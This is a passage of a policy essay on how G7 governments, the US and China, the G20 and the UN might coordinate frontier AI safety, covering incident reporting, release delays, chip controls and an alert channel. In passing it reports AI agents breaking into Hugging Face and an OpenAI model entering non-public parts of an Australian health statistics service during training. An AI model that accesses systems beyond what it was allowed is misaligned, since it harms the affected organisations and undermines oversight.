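A shared incident form would be another good place to start. KPMG notes that the state laws already let developers rely on federal incident reporting if the federal rules are at least as strict. G7 members could make the same arrangement with one another, so that a company would file one report, by the shortest deadline, and every government concerned would receive it. American and European officials already want much the same information. The US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, the day the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the European requests.

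Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than legal wording. The American hacking tests are classified, and the framework for using them is unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Commission has worked around this secrecy by dealing directly with a developer. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. But that arrangement depends on Washington's continued willingness to allow it, and companies may share less if they expect the Commission to use what they share as grounds for a fine.

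Other differences would remain even if every government had the same test results. The EU counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks of a frontier model, while the American state laws focus on mass casualties and very large financial losses. If both the Commission and California accepted a test showing that a model was extremely good at manipulating voters, the Commission might demand changes and California might have no reason to act.

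The deepest disagreement is over who may stop a model and when. The European Commission can already withdraw a model from the European market and wants some authority before release too. The US government wants to keep that decision for itself, partly because it regards American leadership in AI as a form of security. Better evidence could convince both sides that a particular model is dangerous, but it would not settle who should decide whether to stop it.

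## China and other states outside the G7

Even if the G7 governments agreed on who may stop a model, they could stop only models made or sold in their own countries. The G7 has no authority over China's developers, who are close behind the American leaders. Most of the world's people live outside the G7, and an escaped AI agent or a flaw in widely used software can harm them too.

### The outside-competitor objection

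If the G7 holds back a dangerous model and a Chinese developer soon releases one just as capable, the members lose sales and perhaps part of their lead but prevent very little harm, because criminals can use the Chinese model instead. In the invented example of a one-month delay, the group no longer gained from waiting once the chance of such a release reached 60%.

That chance depends on how long the delay is compared with the American lead. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025 Chinese models took an average of seven months to match the best American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months. Dario Amodei's estimate is similar, at six to twelve months at most. The table uses Epoch AI's three figures to show the share of each delay that would pass before an outsider caught up, assuming the outsider released its model immediately.

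| Length of delay | 4-month gap | 7-month gap | 14-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 33% | 58% | 100% |
| 24 months | 17% | 29% | 58% |

The objection therefore has little force against a delay of one to three months, but much more against a delay of a year or more. A halt lasting decades would make no sense without China, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts with an agreement between the United States and China.

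These gaps may be underestimates, because Epoch AI compared released models, while a delay begins when the American model is ready, which can be well before its normal release date. Holding a model back also stops rivals from training models on its answers, a shortcut called distillation. But a Chinese developer might match an American model at hacking, the ability that worries banks most, long before matching it at everything else.

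The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. If hospitals fix security flaws in their software during a two-month delay, those flaws stay fixed when an equally capable Chinese model arrives months later. Biological risks are harder to reduce in advance, so a delay meant to prevent them loses more of its value once a developer outside the G7 catches up.

The objection is stronger against a slowdown in training than against a delay in release, because a developer that stops training loses some of its lead every month.

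### Open-weight models and chips

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the parameters of many of their models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2025 that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than American models. So anyone may be able to download a model with a dangerous ability and strip out its safeguards a few months after that ability first appears in an American model.

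Chinese companies may not keep releasing their strongest models openly. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, and Beijing has its own reasons to worry about criminals with excellent hacking tools. But the G7 can't count on Chinese restraint, and it should assume that it has only as long as the American lead in AI lasts to fix security vulnerabilities.

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to lengthen its lead over China in AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. The controls seem to hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek still produced a strong model a few months later.

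American policy has also changed direction. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, three days before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, his government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

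Chip controls widen the G7's lead over China, which gives the G7 more room to delay a model. The controls also make China less willing to cooperate. A government that wanted both a long lead and a safety agreement with Beijing would have to decide at some point which mattered more.

### What works without China

| Measure | Does it work without China? |
|---|---|
| Shared testing of G7 models | Yes, for those models |
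| Incident warnings and software repairs | Yes, because a repaired flaw stops an attacker whichever model they use |
| A release delay of a few weeks | Mostly, as long as the American lead lasts |
| Release conditions in G7 markets | Partly, because they can cover Chinese products on sale but not files that people have already downloaded |
| A long pause or a low cap on training | No, because Chinese developers would catch up and then move ahead |

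Any safety institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without asking the developer, and the American institute examined DeepSeek's models in 2025. The institutes cannot see the models that Chinese companies use only internally, but most of them cannot see American companies' internal models either.

The objection does not apply to most of what the G7 discussed in 2026, which belongs in the first two rows. Competition from China is a good reason to avoid a long pause, but not to delay a shared form for reporting incidents.

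### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded chip export controls, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

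Xi and Trump agreed to create the channel when Xi was in Washington later that week. They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the next round for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

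Trump seemed less interested in joint rules. In late September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they were setting up a direct channel for serious incidents, partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

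A week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list the subjects Bessent had mentioned. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

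If 700 agents on American servers broke into a Chinese company, as agents did to Hugging Face in July, Beijing would have good reason to suspect American intelligence. A message calling the break-in an accident would not help much, because a real attacker would send the same message. The two governments would need to agree in advance on evidence that the recipient could check, such as the addresses the agents were using and when the developer would shut them down.

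Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI that always stays under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or the alert channel.

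That same day, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reports. As far as public reports show, neither government had confirmed by early December that the November round of the dialogue had taken place or that the channel was working.

The summit produced friendly statements and a phrase that was left undefined. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

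Even a well-designed communication channel may fail when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Officials who know one another from such exchanges may be more likely to take a call when relations are bad.

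### Whether the talks bypass the allies

The other six G7 governments took no part in these talks, although an incident between the two largest AI powers could easily affect them. If the channel worked as Bessent described, Beijing might hear about an escaped American model before Paris or Tokyo did. Bessent also expected to discuss pre-release testing with China when Washington had not yet published its testing framework, so the allies could not compare what each was getting.

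Cold War hotlines are a fairly good precedent for joining later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. France agreed to set up its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain did the same in 1967. Britain, France or Japan could ask Beijing for a similar channel on AI without waiting for a G7 decision.

A simpler request would be for Washington to copy its allies on any alert it sends to China. This would reveal no secrets, since Beijing would have the message too. The United States and China have not yet agreed on a definition of a serious incident. If they do, the G7 could adopt it, so that governments and companies would not have to work with two different definitions.

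The talks also help the allies indirectly. If China accepts a precaution, G7 members can adopt it without fearing that a Chinese competitor will ignore it. A modest agreement between Washington and Beijing on testing might therefore do more for G7 coordination than another G7 statement.

### The November supply-chain pact

In mid-November the United States and some of its partners signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity* in San Francisco, under an American initiative called Pax Silica. An early report, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), cited the Financial Times for a total of nine governments. The State Department's statement of 15 November lists ten, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026): Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the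 United Kingdom and the United States.

Of the ten signatories to the agreement on securing AI supply chains, only Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are in the G7. Officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) still listed ten signatories on 3 December. Some EU members worried that the US rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

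The declaration deals more with security of supply than with the safety of AI models. It covers software, materials and know-how, along with the ports, power systems and data networks that the industry needs. Its signatories want to depend less on any one source, which in practice mostly means China. They also want to stop what Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, calls the "unauthorised transfer or misuse" of technology. Its five working groups deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre, and the security and resilience of technology. None is responsible for testing models or handling incidents like the one in July.

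The pact commits its members to little so far. It has no common list of controlled technologies and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. Washington has proposed a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times raises questions about who will pay for them and monitor the results.

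The pact could still support safety work later. Governments that track chips to keep them from smugglers will have some of the records that inspectors would need to check compliance with a cap on training. But the signatories would have to let inspectors use the records for this different purpose, and China would put little trust in figures from a group it sees as hostile.

China's foreign ministry replied on 16 November that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". Beijing has an obvious interest in this argument, since it would lose sales and influence if it were excluded. It has also used its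 own control of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need, to put pressure on other countries.

### A small group, the G20 or the United Nations

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Includes China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU taking part | Consensus, not binding | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus, not binding | Yes |
| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Majority vote, mostly not binding | Yes |
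| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Nine votes and no veto, can bind every UN member | Yes, with a veto |

A small group can start and admit others later, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. Pax Silica has already grown this way. India was not in the original grouping of December 2025, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but it signed the declaration eleven months later. AI principles have also spread quickly. OECD members adopted a set in May 2019, and a month later the G20 countries, including China, endorsed principles drawn from the same text.

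More demanding rules spread less easily. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and more than 100 countries later joined them. France and China refused, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having because the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped. But its founders included both main nuclear rivals, while the G7 includes only one of the two main rivals in AI, the United States. In this respect, the talks between the United States and China are closer to the 1963 treaty than the G7 is.

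Britain hopes to take international AI norms to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain was already planning this after the Paris meeting of 9 November. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

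The G20 has the advantage of bringing the United States and China together at leaders' level with India, Brazil and other large countries. Xi's call at Shenzhen for human control of AI suggests that China could accept the compact's first subject, at least in general terms. Disclosure and independent checks will be harder for China to accept, because they would expose Chinese companies to foreign scrutiny. Trump's hostility to global rules is just as big a problem. With Russia also a member, a G20 text is likely to be vague, though it might still include an agreed format for reporting incidents.

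The United Nations has the widest membership, and the 20 countries behind the September call for control of frontier models want its members to explore creating a new institution. The General Assembly can act without American consent. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The panel can study risks but can't require companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek to give it access to their laboratories.

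Only the UN Security Council could oblige every country to act. It held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the day Xi's state visit to the United States began. The United States and China are both permanent members, and any of the five permanent members can veto a binding resolution. The Council could therefore give legal force to something the two countries had already agreed, such as a duty to report escaped AI agents, but it could not force either of them to accept more.

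### The complaint of the excluded

The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's population. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that all of them belonged to each of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries belonged to none. For those 118 governments, a G7 rule on frontier AI would be another decision by rich countries about a technology that affects everybody.

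Some harm from frontier AI has already reached countries outside the G7. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A warning system open only to G7 members would have excluded Australia.

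Excluded countries can also weaken G7 rules. They may host data centres for companies that want to avoid a limit, or buy Chinese models because nobody offered them a place in the alternative. Public opinion can be an obstacle even when a government is friendly. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports large protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

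Defenders of small groups reply that seven governments that mostly trust one another can agree on a test or a reporting form in months, while the UN's 193 members might need years and finish with something weaker. Most frontier developers are based in G7 countries, so those governments can reduce much of the danger by regulating their own companies. A country outside the G7, such as Kenya, loses nothing if the United States makes OpenAI report its incidents, and is probably safer.

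This reply is convincing for rules that the G7 countries impose on themselves. It is much weaker for rules that deny something to others, such as limits on who may buy chips or use a model to repair a power grid. Countries restricted by those rules have a strong claim to a say in them. With little effort and without China's agreement, the G7 could meet part of the complaint by sending incident warnings to any country they affect and publishing its test methods for anyone to use, including China.
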